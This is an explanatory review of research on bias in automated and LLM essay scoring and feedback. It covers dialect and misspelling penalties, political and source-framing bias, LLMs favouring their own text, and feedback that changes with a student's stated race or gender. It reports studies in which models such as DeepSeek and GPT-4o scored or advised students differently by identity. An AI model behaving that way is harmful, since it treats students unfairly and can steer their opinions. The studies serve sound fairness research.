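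Every alteration lowered scores relative to the baseline, and stronger alterations generally lowered them more. Misspelling had the largest effect, but at "20 percent" it changed many more words than replacing nouns with Spanish ones did, because any word can be misspelled. The results for light alterations are the ones relevant to classrooms, since few students misspell most of the words they write.

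Some individual scores also rose or fell far more than the average change. Among the weakest quarter of essays, with 40 percent of the eligible words replaced by Spanish look-alikes, one essay went from 15 points to 60 and another from 45 to 0. Meng and colleagues picked these as extreme cases, and some of the change is noise. But in almost every comparison, scores for altered essays varied more than repeated scores for unaltered ones. A multilingual student can therefore get a less reliable score even where the average penalty is small, and correcting for that average would not make the score more reliable.

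### African American English

Human raters are the natural comparison for any machine result on dialect. *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment* (Johnson and VanBrackle, 2012) reports a good matched-pair experiment on them. Johnson and VanBrackle took three essays from a writing exam that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass: one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had passed with a high mark. They removed all surface errors and made three versions of each essay, each with eight new "errors". One version had features of African American English, such as "hisself" for "himself". Another had typical errors of people learning English, and the third had errors that speakers of standard English make, such as misspellings and comma splices. The exam office mixed the nine essays into the normal marking, so the raters didn't know about the experiment, which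 produced 358 usable ratings.

For the middle essay, the odds of failing were 6.1 times as high with African American features as with standard-English errors, and 7.6 times as high as with learners' errors. A ratio of 6.1 means that if 20 percent of raters failed the version with standard-English errors, about 60 percent would fail the version with African American features. For the best essay, the ratios were 9.1 against standard-English errors and 4.2 against learners' errors. For the weakest essay, the odds of failing were 4.2 times as high with African American features as with learners' errors. By the published ratios, they were only about twice as high as with standard-English errors, a difference that Johnson and VanBrackle do not list among their significant results.

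The versions differed in more than dialect, since a reader may see a non-standard verb as a more serious fault than a comma splice. Johnson and VanBrackle respond that the learners' errors were about as serious as the dialect features, yet raters forgave them far more readily. The raters were therefore responding to more than the number or seriousness of the faults. The exact ratios are not very reliable because there was only one essay at each level, but the direction was consistent. An automated scorer trained on ratings like these could learn the same bias.

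In 2025, Siedahmed and colleagues, including Jaclyn Ocumpaugh of the University of Pennsylvania, tried a similar experiment on GPT-4. Earlier researchers had altered an essay to test human graders, who penalised African American grammar more steeply than bad writing. Siedahmed's team found that GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than people's, but in some conditions the model still reacted more strongly to dialect in a good essay than to weak syntax and word choice in a bad one. Two changes reduced the bias without eliminating it. When the team lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, bad essays consistently scored below good essays with dialect features. The team also tried a prompt that described the dialect's grammar and asked the model to treat the essays as if students had been told to write in their own voice.

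The maths experiment by Siedahmed and colleagues found no such penalty. They collected 394 answers from ASSISTments, an American online learning platform, choosing schools with many African American students. Each answer contained one of four features: multiple negatives, "is" or "was" with any subject, "done" as a past tense ("I done it this way"), or habitual "be". For every answer they made a copy with that one feature standardised:

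- **Original:** "No. Because you is adding 200 and then subtracting 100."
- **Standard version:** "No. Because you are adding 200 and then subtracting 100."

GPT-4o scored both sets from 0 to 4 for mathematical understanding. The originals averaged 1.36 and the standard versions 1.39, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This agrees with the results for Jadhav and colleagues' maths answers, where style drew almost no penalties. It is weaker evidence about dialect as a whole, because the researchers changed only one feature per answer and most of the standard versions still contained other dialect features or typing errors. The test could also have been more sensitive. Its margin of error ran from 0.13 points against the originals to 0.09 in their favour, about as wide as one would expect from two unrelated sets of answers, and near-identical pairs should allow a narrower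 one. The experiment could have missed a penalty of 0.13 points per question, which would lower a student's mark by about 3 points out of 100 on an assignment of 25 such questions.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which named the four dialect features and told GPT-4o not to mark students down for them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the standard versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the instruction may counteract a bias. But the second prompt also dropped the first prompt's requirement that work receiving the top score come "with complete explanation or justification". A more lenient rubric would raise scores for both versions, and most of the increase was common to both. Only the extra 0.08 for the original answers could reflect the dialect features, and the researchers did not test whether it was more than chance.

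*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a crowdworker. The models rated the texts from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression, and gave the African American English versions lower scores for intelligence and politeness and higher scores for aggression. The gaps grew when a model rated both versions together, and in some cases grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

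The models were rating tweets for stereotypical traits rather than for the quality of an argument, so we can't infer the size of any effect on essay scores from these results. But a teacher who pastes two essays into a chatbot and asks which is better is also making a side-by-side comparison, and a test that submits essays one at a time might miss a bias that appears only in that format. Kondapally and colleagues also retrained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gaps on some traits when the model saw tweets one at a time, but did not consistently narrow them in side-by-side comparisons.

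### Length, polish and machine-like prose

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the opposite experiment, keeping the style and removing the content. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Commercial scoring programs, including e-rater, gave its essays high marks, and ETS later developed a filter to catch them. The experiment showed that those programs could give a high score to an essay without any sensible content. It did not measure how often real students gained from padding, and it provides little evidence about LLMs, which don't compute a score from a fixed list of features.

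LLMs appear to have a different weakness. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared human scores with scores from ChatGPT and Llama. Human raters tended to give higher scores to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar, while the models seemed to lower their scores for mistakes. In a later study with newer models, Mathew and colleagues ran a grammar checker on the essays with the highest possible human score, and it flagged at least one error in each, most often in spelling. The models tended to mark good essays down for such errors and often mentioned them in their feedback.

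Neither study altered any essays, so they can't establish what caused the lower scores. But together with the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues and Meng and colleagues measured, they make it likely that LLMs give more credit for surface correctness than human raters do. There is less evidence about formulaic structure. A matched-pair test of it would move an essay's thesis from the last paragraph to the first and leave the argument otherwise intact, but none of the experiments described here did that.

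If polish earns marks, essays written by LLMs should do well, since they contain few slips. A scorer might also favour machine prose whatever its quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could often distinguish their own summaries of news articles from those by people or other models, and tended to score their own higher. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own output better, the preference grew. News summaries are short and leave little room for argument, so essay scorers may not show the same preference, but the finding is a reason to test them for it. The test would need pairs of human and machine essays that people judge equally good, because otherwise the machine's essay might score higher for being better.

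Human readers can also favour machine prose if their rubric rewards what machines do well. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three Korean-literature undergraduates had given to 30 Korean essays, six by students and 24 by four LLMs. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The LLM essays averaged 71.8 and the student essays 53.4, a gap of 18.35 points. Two formal criteria, correct spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7 percent of the gap. Every reader gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling.

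The students did better on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, though the readers agreed poorly on these. The gap between students and LLMs was much smaller at high-school level (8.6 points) than at elementary level (24.8), partly because the students' scores rose with age and the LLMs' scores did not rise as much.

Six student essays are far too few to support a general claim about whether students or LLMs write better. The readers had also helped to design the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from machines, and they recorded a guess about each essay's source as they scored it. The breakdown by criterion still helps explain the LLMs' lead. Expression counted for half the points in this rubric, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework it drew on. But removing spelling and register would still leave a gap of about 10 points, so the weight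 on formal correctness accounts for only part of the lead. A scoring program that applied the rubric perfectly would reproduce that lead even if it had no bias of its own.

### Whether a penalty for dialect is an error

So far "penalty" has meant only a lower score. Writing teachers have long disagreed about whether it is a mistake to lower a score for dialect, and no experiment on a scorer can settle that question.

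In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, the main American association of college writing teachers, adopted a resolution called *Students' Right to Their Own Language*. It affirmed students' right to the dialect they grew up with and called the idea of a single standard American dialect a myth. Its linguistic argument is hard to dispute. Habitual "be", for instance, makes a distinction that standard English needs an adverb to express, and a student who uses it correctly is following the grammar of their dialect rather than failing to write standard English.

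April Baker-Bell, an education scholar, goes further in her book *Linguistic Justice* (2020). Thompson and Pokhrel, in *GenAI*, summarise her aim as dismantling oppressive ideas about language and "white linguistic supremacy". On this view, the word "standard" is misleading because it presents one group's usage as neutral. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of dialect bias in the models that developers use to judge chatbot answers, uses the term "White Mainstream English" for that reason. *Language and Linguistic Justice*, a University of Michigan guide for teachers, likewise describes scholars' objection that universities privilege one dialect of English and leave little room for others.

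The best-known reply comes from Lisa Delpit, a Black educator who shares much of this concern. In *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988), she argued that schools and workplaces follow the rules of what she called the culture of power, which children from powerful families learn at home and other children need to be taught explicitly. A teacher who doesn't teach these rules, out of respect for a student's dialect, may leave that student shut out. Delpit also wanted schools to value the language that children bring with them, so her argument supports teaching standard English but not deducting marks for dialect in every assignment.

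The Georgia exam prompted the same argument in the 1970s. In 1974, 37 percent of candidates at the state's three predominantly Black colleges passed it, compared with 71.4 percent across the university system, and critics called it racist. Charles Nash, a Black administrator who had helped create the exam, answered that its purpose was to find weaknesses and correct them. Johnson and VanBrackle quote him as saying, "It would be far more racist not to do that." They also cite research in which prospective employers reacted most negatively to errors associated with non-standard dialects. The employers' prejudice does not make the dialect defective, but a student may well want to be warned about it before applying for a job.

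Teachers who favour linguistic justice also have doubts. Thompson did not want to push her mostly multilingual students towards standard English, but her course was supposed to prepare them for other courses that would require it. Pokhrel, who teaches at a historically Black university, found that some students who argued for the value of other Englishes still seemed to want to write in standard English. She also worried about inviting students to mix dialects in their essays and then having a white, monolingual teacher grade the result. An automated scorer that gave credit for "authentic" dialect would raise the same problem, because it would need a standard for what counts as authentic.

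Much of the practical disagreement goes away once the construct is clear. Take the student who wrote "you is adding 200".

| What the test measures | Proper effect of "you is" on the score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | None |
| Quality of argument, with no criterion for language | None |
| Command of standard written English | A lower score on that criterion, no larger than for a comparable departure from the standard |
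| "Good writing", with errors mentioned but not defined | Unclear until the rubric defines an error |

In the first two rows, Baker-Bell and Delpit could agree that a deduction is wrong, because misreporting how well a student can add doesn't teach her standard English. By the same reasoning, the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues and Meng and colleagues found were errors to the extent that the altered essays kept their content, since the prompts had excluded language from the construct. ETS was considering a similar question years earlier. *Writing Differences in Teacher Performance Assessments* (Wylie and Szpara, 2003) examined features other than edited American English in portfolios that African American and white teachers had submitted for a national teaching certificate, and ETS indexed the report under construct-irrelevant variance.

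Where standard English is part of the construct, comparing an original essay with a corrected version is not enough to show bias, because the original should score lower under the rubric. A more informative test compares dialect features with an equal number of other departures from the standard, as Johnson and VanBrackle did. Their raters' rubric mentioned "numerous mechanical errors", which justified marking the essays down but not treating eight African American features as far worse than eight errors typical of learners. Where a rubric scores traits separately, researchers can also check that the dialect features lower the score for conventions but not the score for ideas.

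The fourth row describes many classroom rubrics, and an LLM given one has to fill the gap with whatever it learned in training. A school can fix that by stating which departures from standard English count and how much. That would not satisfy Baker-Bell, who objects to making standard English the criterion at all. A scorer could follow such a rubric exactly, and so be value-neutral in the sense used here, and she would still consider the grade unfair.

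## Whether the position an essay argues changes its score

A researcher can standardise a dialect feature by editing a word or two, but turning a defence of the Electoral College into an attack on it means rewriting the argument. The two essays in a test of viewpoint bias therefore differ in many ways, and someone has to judge that they are equally good. Almost no published experiments have had a machine score equally good student essays on opposite sides of a political question, and most of the evidence that people cite comes from related tasks.

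Comparing the average scores of real essays on each side can't show whether the position itself changes the score. If essays against the Electoral College score higher, better writers may have chosen that side, or the reading passages provided with the question may have contained more material supporting it.

The position an essay argues could affect its score without anyone intending it. Two of e-rater's features compare an essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the topic. If most of the good earlier essays took one side, a good essay on the other side would contain fewer of the expected words. Neural networks and LLMs could acquire a political preference in the same ways as a preference for a style or dialect. These are only possibilities until someone measures the effect.

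### Essays that argue for something offensive

Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) ran the closest experiment on essays in *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?*, though their purpose was to find out whether scorers give high marks to essays that promote harmful opinions. They took 50 questions on sensitive subjects, such as quotas for women on company boards, from a collection of essays for IELTS, an English-language test. Two LLMs wrote essays in response, some in the voice of "a terrible person" or a similar character. The researchers labelled an essay harmful if it discriminated against a group, stirred up hatred or defended something morally condemnable. They kept only the essays whose label they all agreed on, which left 190 harmful essays and 100 ordinary argumentative ones.

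Four older neural scorers, trained on human-scored IELTS essays, scored the harmful essays slightly higher on average than the ordinary ones, by 0.04 to 0.51 points on a six-point scale. Four small LLMs, given a short instruction that did not mention harm, scored the harmful essays 0.92 to 1.84 points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that both kinds of scorer fail to consider ethics, but the LLMs' lower scores for harmful essays don't fit that conclusion.

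The LLMs' scores evidently reflected something that the older scorers missed. One obvious explanation is the opinions themselves, since developers train LLMs to avoid harmful content. Another is the quality of the arguments, since one of the prompts asked for arguments unethical enough to make readers cringe, and a sweeping claim about a whole sex or race is also badly supported. No human scored these essays, so we can't tell how much of the gap they deserved. The older scorers' results suggest that the harmful essays were no worse on the surface, but those scorers assess arguments poorly.

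Hate speech is also very different from ordinary political disagreement. A student can oppose board quotas without insulting women, and we can infer little about how a model would score that essay from the penalty of a point or more it gives an essay that does insult them.

### LLMs as judges between two sides

Several experiments ask an LLM to judge short texts arguing opposite positions, rather than essays. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. Each of five LLMs wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side. Another copy of the same model then judged the two answers, either by scoring each separately from 0 to 10 or by choosing the better one, with a tie allowed. The instructions mentioned helpfulness,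 relevance, accuracy and depth.

The models often declined to take a side when they answered the questions directly. They did this much less often as judges, especially when they saw both answers together. Scoring the answers separately also reduced neutrality on controversial questions, but the judges tended to give equal scores when both sides were well argued. GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word answers such as "yes", which suggests that it was grading the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

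This looks close to essay scoring, but the measure of neutrality was the share of exact ties, which is too strict. A judge that favors neither side but gives any good answer a 7 or an 8 with equal probability would produce ties only half the time. Bias would show up as one side winning more often than the other across many equally good pairs. The word "accuracy" in the instructions may also have led the models to judge whether the position was right, which is usually not part of a rubric for argumentative writing.

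Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, examined which side won. Four LLMs debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In debates where the models swapped sides, the judge chose the same position in 84.5 percent of the repeated trials, so its choice depended little on which model argued for it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Some positions are also easier to defend, as they point out, and a fair judge would keep choosing those too.

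Carro and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a different task. It had to choose between two arguments by the same model, one for the position that model had favoured when asked and one against it, on criteria that included clarity and relevance. GPT-5 tended to prefer the argument that went against the writing model's own view. GPT-5's own views had not been measured, so this doesn't prove that it can set them aside. But the contrast with the earlier task suggests that wording matters. Asking which side wins invites an opinion on the question much more than asking which argument is clearer. A rubric that awards points for being "convincing" is probably more exposed to viewpoint bias than one that awards them for supporting each claim.

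### When the judge is told who wrote the text

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, kept each text the same and varied the description of its author. Four LLMs each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements on each of 24 topics, from vaccination mandates to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no author named and nine times with a description such as "a person from China" or the name of an LLM, for 192,000 ratings in all.

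When no author was named, average agreement was above 0.9 for nearly every combination of writer and judge. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's press release on the version published in *Science Advances*, presents this as good news, but it is much weaker evidence of neutrality than the title suggests. The researchers had asked each model to state the position it thought was right, so the models were mostly rating opinions they shared. A judge that gives 0.95 to every statement in favour of universal healthcare might give 0.2 to a statement against it, and this experiment would not have shown that.

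The evidence that naming an author has an effect is more convincing. When the statements were attributed to a Chinese author, average agreement fell in all four models. For DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, it fell by 6 points out of 100 across all topics and by 24 points on the three topics in international politics. On those three topics, agreement fell by less than 3 points for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23 points on the war in Ukraine and rose by 1 on the war in Gaza. Since the three topics had equal numbers of statements, its agreement on the third, Taiwan, must have fallen by an average of about 51 points.

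DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 0.85 when the writer was "a person" and at 0 when the writer was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of public healthcare at 0.95 for an unspecified writer and at 0 for an American. Germani and Spitale argue that the models penalised a mismatch between the opinion and the nationality, rather than the nationality itself. In a classroom, that would hurt students who disagree with what people assume their group believes.

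The prompt asked for ratings of agreement, not grades, and a model that disagrees with a paragraph may still recognise that it is well written. Warr, Oster and Isaac (2023) did test scores for student writing, by giving ChatGPT identical passages with different descriptions of the student. According to the abstract, reproduced in Punya Mishra's *BAIS*, scores were higher when the prompt stated the student's race than when it left it out, but they did not differ significantly between Black and white students. The abstract also describes a subtler prejudice, and the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that the model changed its scores in response to cues about race, income and schooling.

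Warr and her colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and varied details about the student but not the opinion in the essay. Their result is still a good reason to keep names and background out of a scoring prompt. Doing so won't remove every sign of a student's identity, because students often say who they are in their essays, especially when their experience is part of the argument.

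### Why left-leaning answers don't prove biased grading

Plenty of evidence suggests that LLMs lean left when they answer political questions. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) cites a Stanford survey in which more than 10,000 Americans saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how 40 LLMs would vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases with how real justices voted, and places every model to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. *MillStone* (2025) summarises several studies with similar results, including one that found models were fairly balanced before tuning and leaned left after it.

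To get from these answers to a biased grade takes one more step, which a simple equation makes clear:

score = quality + b × agreement

Agreement is how closely an essay's position matches the answers the model gives when asked, and b is how much agreement affects the score. If two essays are equally good but argue opposite sides, their scores differ by b times the difference in agreement. Studies of political lean measure the difference in agreement but not b. If b is zero, the model gives both essays the same score, even if its own answers are very one-sided. The value of b could also be negative, if training against political bias made the model score essays too high when they contradict its answers.

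Most teachers also have political opinions and have to grade students who don't share them. For *Fair and Balanced?*, Musgrave and Rom (2015) had teaching assistants at various institutions grade anonymous undergraduate essays. They concluded that the evidence for partisan bias was much weaker than activists had claimed. This result shows that one can't infer biased grading from a grader's opinions, and the same caution should apply to an LLM until someone has tested it. It doesn't show that there was no bias, and because the essays were anonymous, the study couldn't measure how teachers treat students whose politics they already know.

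Reward models, which developers use to score an LLM's answers during training, come a little closer to grading. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues gave reward models pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. All the openly available models they tried favoured the left-leaning statements. They also trained new models on data about factual truth, after removing explicitly political content, and these still favoured the left in 11 of 12 comparisons. But a bare statement contains no argument to assess, and schools don't mark essays with reward models. The result shows that training can build a political preference into a program that scores text, but not that the preference would remain if the program applied a rubric about structure and evidence.

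In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan wanted to use three LLMs to rate the political lean of other models' answers, and first tested them on three sample texts. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The −62.3 describes the text's politics, not its quality, but it can easily be mistaken for biased grading, especially since Khetan and Khetan write that the judges "strongly penalize right responses".

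Even the balanced text's score of 15.5 may reflect the scale more than the judges. The overall score combines ten traits, five liberal and five conservative. One is "nuanced pragmatism", which seems to be the liberal counterpart of "moral certainty". If so, a balanced text would score further left because balance naturally involves nuance. One balanced text is not enough to check this.

The AI companies' own tests also examine what a model writes rather than how it grades. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI wrote questions in five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and checked whether ChatGPT's answers stayed objective. Signs of bias included dismissing the user's view and presenting only one side. NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* includes the objection that changing a question's slant changes what is being asked, so the same answer may not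 suit both versions. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compares how thoroughly and willingly the model responds to each.

A company could adapt that design to grading by having the model score two opposing essays instead of writing them. A school can learn from a good result on either current test that a chatbot will help students on both sides about equally well, but neither test measures b.

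These tests also depend on an LLM to recognise slant. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average rating of three LLM judges and that of three people on 100 politically relevant responses. That is enough to detect a general tendency across many texts, but not to decide whether a particular comment on a student's essay was slanted.

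### Rubrics that grade values openly

Some exams deliberately award marks for values. The essay in Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the ENEM, has five criteria worth 200 points each. The fifth requires the student to propose a solution to the problem under discussion that respects human rights. Until 2017, an essay that violated human rights scored zero overall. A court suspended that rule shortly before the 2017 exam, after a legal challenge on grounds of free expression, and a violation now loses the student only the 200 points for the fifth criterion. In China, the marking standard for the essay in the university entrance exam lists "healthy thought" among the criteria for content, next to relevance and sincere feeling.

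Automated scorers can learn such criteria, though perhaps not in the way the examiners intend. Brazilian researchers train scoring programs on essays with a separate mark for each ENEM criterion, including the fifth. But that mark also depends on how complete the proposal is, for instance whether it specifies who should act and how. Few students advocate violating anyone's rights, so a program could predict the fifth mark well by checking for completeness, without learning to recognise a violation. High agreement with human markers would not reveal the problem. The problem would be even harder to detect with "healthy thought", because a program trained on total scores would have no separate mark for that criterion.

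When an LLM scores the essays, the examiner can write the rule into the prompt. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave their four models a detailed rubric, then added an instruction to rescore any essay with discriminatory content, hate speech or "ethical issues". The table shows the average scores out of 6.

| Model | Ordinary essays, rubric only | Ordinary essays, with harm rule | Harmful essays, rubric only | Harmful essays, with harm rule |
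|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.09 | 4.98 | 3.15 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.02 | 5.17 | 3.14 | 2.59 |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.58 | 5.04 | 4.89 | 3.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.89 | 4.77 | 4.00 | 3.29 |

The rule lowered the scores of harmful essays in every model, by 0.55 to 1.10 points. The drop may be larger for Llama 3, since the paper also gives the model's score for these essays without the rule as 3.41. But under the rule, Qwen2 also took about half a point off the ordinary essays, which the researchers had unanimously judged not to be harmful. On real IELTS essays, the rule slightly improved agreement with human scores, by 0.007 to 0.019 in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that human markers consider ethics too, but the gain could also come from asking the model to look at the essay a second time.

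LLMs recognised harm unevenly when asked, in a separate task, to sort the essays into harmful and argumentative. Llama 3.1 caught 74 percent of the harmful essays but also labelled 10 percent of the argumentative ones harmful. GPT-4 Turbo mislabelled only 5 percent of the argumentative essays but missed more than half of the harmful ones. If the argumentative essays that a model wrongly flags mostly argue for unpopular but defensible positions, a rule meant to penalise hatred would also penalise dissent.

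An open rule of this sort differs from a hidden preference because students can read it before they write and opponents can challenge it, as happened in Brazil. A scorer that applies the ENEM's published rule on human rights is still value-neutral, but one that also deducted marks for a proposal to cut taxes would not be.

The distinction depends on how clearly the rule is worded. Kim and colleagues' instruction covered support for views that "could be considered morally objectionable". Many people find a defence of abortion morally objectionable, and many others object to an essay against it, so the model has to decide which objections count. The phrase "healthy thought" leaves even more to the marker's judgement. A rule against calling for violence towards a group would leave much less room for a model's own preferences.

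## What AI feedback tells students to change, and how it varies with who they are

Teachers who ask an LLM for comments on a draft usually specify the task but not the teaching approach. The model's defaults then determine whether the student gets comments on spelling, evidence or the structure of the argument. These defaults already amount to a preference for some kinds of feedback over others, and they change when the prompt describes the student.

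### What LLMs comment on by default

For *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 trained writing instructors and four LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, comment on 69 argumentative essays by American twelfth graders. All followed the same instructions, which tied each comment on a passage to one of five parts of an argument, such as a claim or a rebuttal. About 40 percent of these comments were on claims, for both instructors and models. The two groups differed more in how they commented than in which parts of the argument they commented on.

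| Average | Instructors | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 37.9 | 87.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| Questions per 100 words | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| "I", "we" and similar, per 100 words | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| "You", "your" and similar, per 100 words | 5.19 | 3.75 |

Instructors typically wrote short remarks, as one person to another, sometimes with a question, while LLMs typically wrote long assessments in university-level prose. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also highlighted more than 80 percent of each essay, compared with 43 percent for the average instructor.

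The models also resembled one another. When commenting on an essay's counterclaims, two models picked overlapping sentences 66 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for two instructors. A student is therefore more likely to hear something new about an essay from a second teacher than from a second chatbot.

Two other instructors, who didn't know where each comment came from, rated the LLMs' comments higher on everything except tone. Much of that lead came from the LLMs' comments being longer. Adjusting for length cut their advantage in specificity from 1.85 points to 0.45 on a five-point scale. The ratings covered only five essays.

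*FOXGLOVE* can't show what LLMs discuss without specific instructions, because everyone was told to discuss the argument. *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* (Mah, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper contrast between LLM feedback and that of 12 expert teachers. The LLMs mostly corrected single sentences and treated students as novices who needed remedial help, while the teachers commented at several levels and treated students as writers with choices to make. LLMs may discuss the argument when told to and otherwise mostly correct sentences, which would explain both results, though the earlier study by Mah, Tan and colleagues also used older models.

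*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that in higher education, the tone of teachers' comments varied more with the student's grade than the tone of LLM comments did. On its scale, where positive numbers mean positive wording, the teachers' average rose steadily with the grade, to 0.45 for the best students. Comments from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini averaged 0.37 to 0.40 and varied little with the grade, so a weak student could read a friendly comment without realising how weak the work was. The LLM comments were also shorter, at 23 to 28 words against the teachers' 59, so the long comments in *FOXGLOVE* probably result as much from the prompt as from the models.

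### Twelve descriptions of the same writer

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested what happens to AI feedback when the prompt also describes the student. They took 600 eighth graders' persuasive essays from the PERSUADE collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay in the role of a middle-school English teacher.

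The baseline prompt included nothing about the student. Twelve other versions each added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." Tan and colleagues compared the other racial labels with white, female with male, low-achieving with high-achieving, and unmotivated with motivated. They compared the labels for English learners and students with a learning disability with the baseline.

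To find the words that marked each label, they used a log-odds method. For each word it calculates

z = log(odds of the word in labelled comments ÷ odds in comparison comments) ÷ standard error

Suppose "grammar" appears 300 times in 50,000 words of comments for English learners and 150 times in 50,000 words for unlabelled students. The odds of the word are about twice as high in the first set, so the log odds ratio is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing that by its standard error, roughly √(1/300 + 1/150), or 0.1, gives a z of about 7. With counts of 6 and 3, the ratio would be the same but z would be only about 1, which could easily be chance. The full method also adjusts each count for how common the word is overall, so rare words don't produce extreme ratios.

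Tan and colleagues kept only words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. They removed function words and topic words such as "alien", kept only words that were significant for more than one model, and took the top 20 for each label. They then read the comments containing these words.

### How the advice changes

Some of the published comments show the contrast within a single model.

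| Model | Label and comment | Comparison and comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **Black:** consider how "community service can specifically empower you and your peers" | **White:** "Try to avoid informal language and first-person perspective in an argumentative essay." |
| GPT-4o | **Hispanic:** "Remember to capitalize the pronoun 'I' in every case." | **White:** "Consider providing more specific evidence from the article" |
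| GPT-4o | **English learner:** "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." | **No label:** "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." |
| GPT-3.5 | **Female:** add how community service "can specifically benefit girls like us" | **Male:** "Try to add more reasoning" |

Tan and colleagues chose these comments to illustrate each label, and the two comments in the same row may be about different essays. The word lists are better evidence because they cover all the comments, and they show the same pattern. "Experience", "personal" and "powerful" distinguished the comments for students labelled Black. GPT-4o called one such student's personal story "powerful" and suggested adding more about how it could connect with other people's experiences. Comments for students labelled white more often discouraged writing in the first person. Two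 students who handed in the same letter could therefore learn opposite lessons about whether personal experience belongs in an argument.

A few comments also suggested what to argue. One from Llama 3.3 suggested that a student labelled Asian use a "cultural perspective" to argue that compulsory service would take time from academic work. For a student labelled Hispanic, a GPT-4o comment gave family responsibilities as an example of something more important to do. A GPT-3.5 comment pointed a student labelled Black towards the benefits of service for "young Black leaders". In these examples, the feedback steers students towards different sides of the principal's question depending on their label. The word lists do not measure how often this happened, but such a bias would affect students' opinions without showing up in their scores.

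Tan and colleagues also measured the share of words in the comments, excluding function words and topic words, that came from each label's 20 words. This table shows the change in that share from the baseline, in percentage points, controlling for essay quality and the student's real background.

| Label | Examples from its word list | Share with no label | Change with this label | Change with the opposite label |
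|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | should, spelling, avoid, unclear | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (high-achieving) |
| English learner | formal, vocabulary, verb, mistake | 4.9% | +3.8 | – |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | +3.3 | – |
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic, our | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (white) |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (white) |
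| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (white) |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, feel | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting, love | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

In the first row, comments written without a label were closer to those for low achievers than to those for high achievers. Tan told The Hechinger Report that these default comments were rather discouraging and focused on corrections, which matches what Mah and colleagues saw.

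The label "Black" nearly tripled the share of words associated with it, but that share started very low, so the increase was fewer than two words in every hundred counted. A student would hardly notice that in one comment. An increase was also almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues picked the words from the same comments in which they then measured them. The effect sizes are therefore more informative than the significance tests, though they are probably a little too large.

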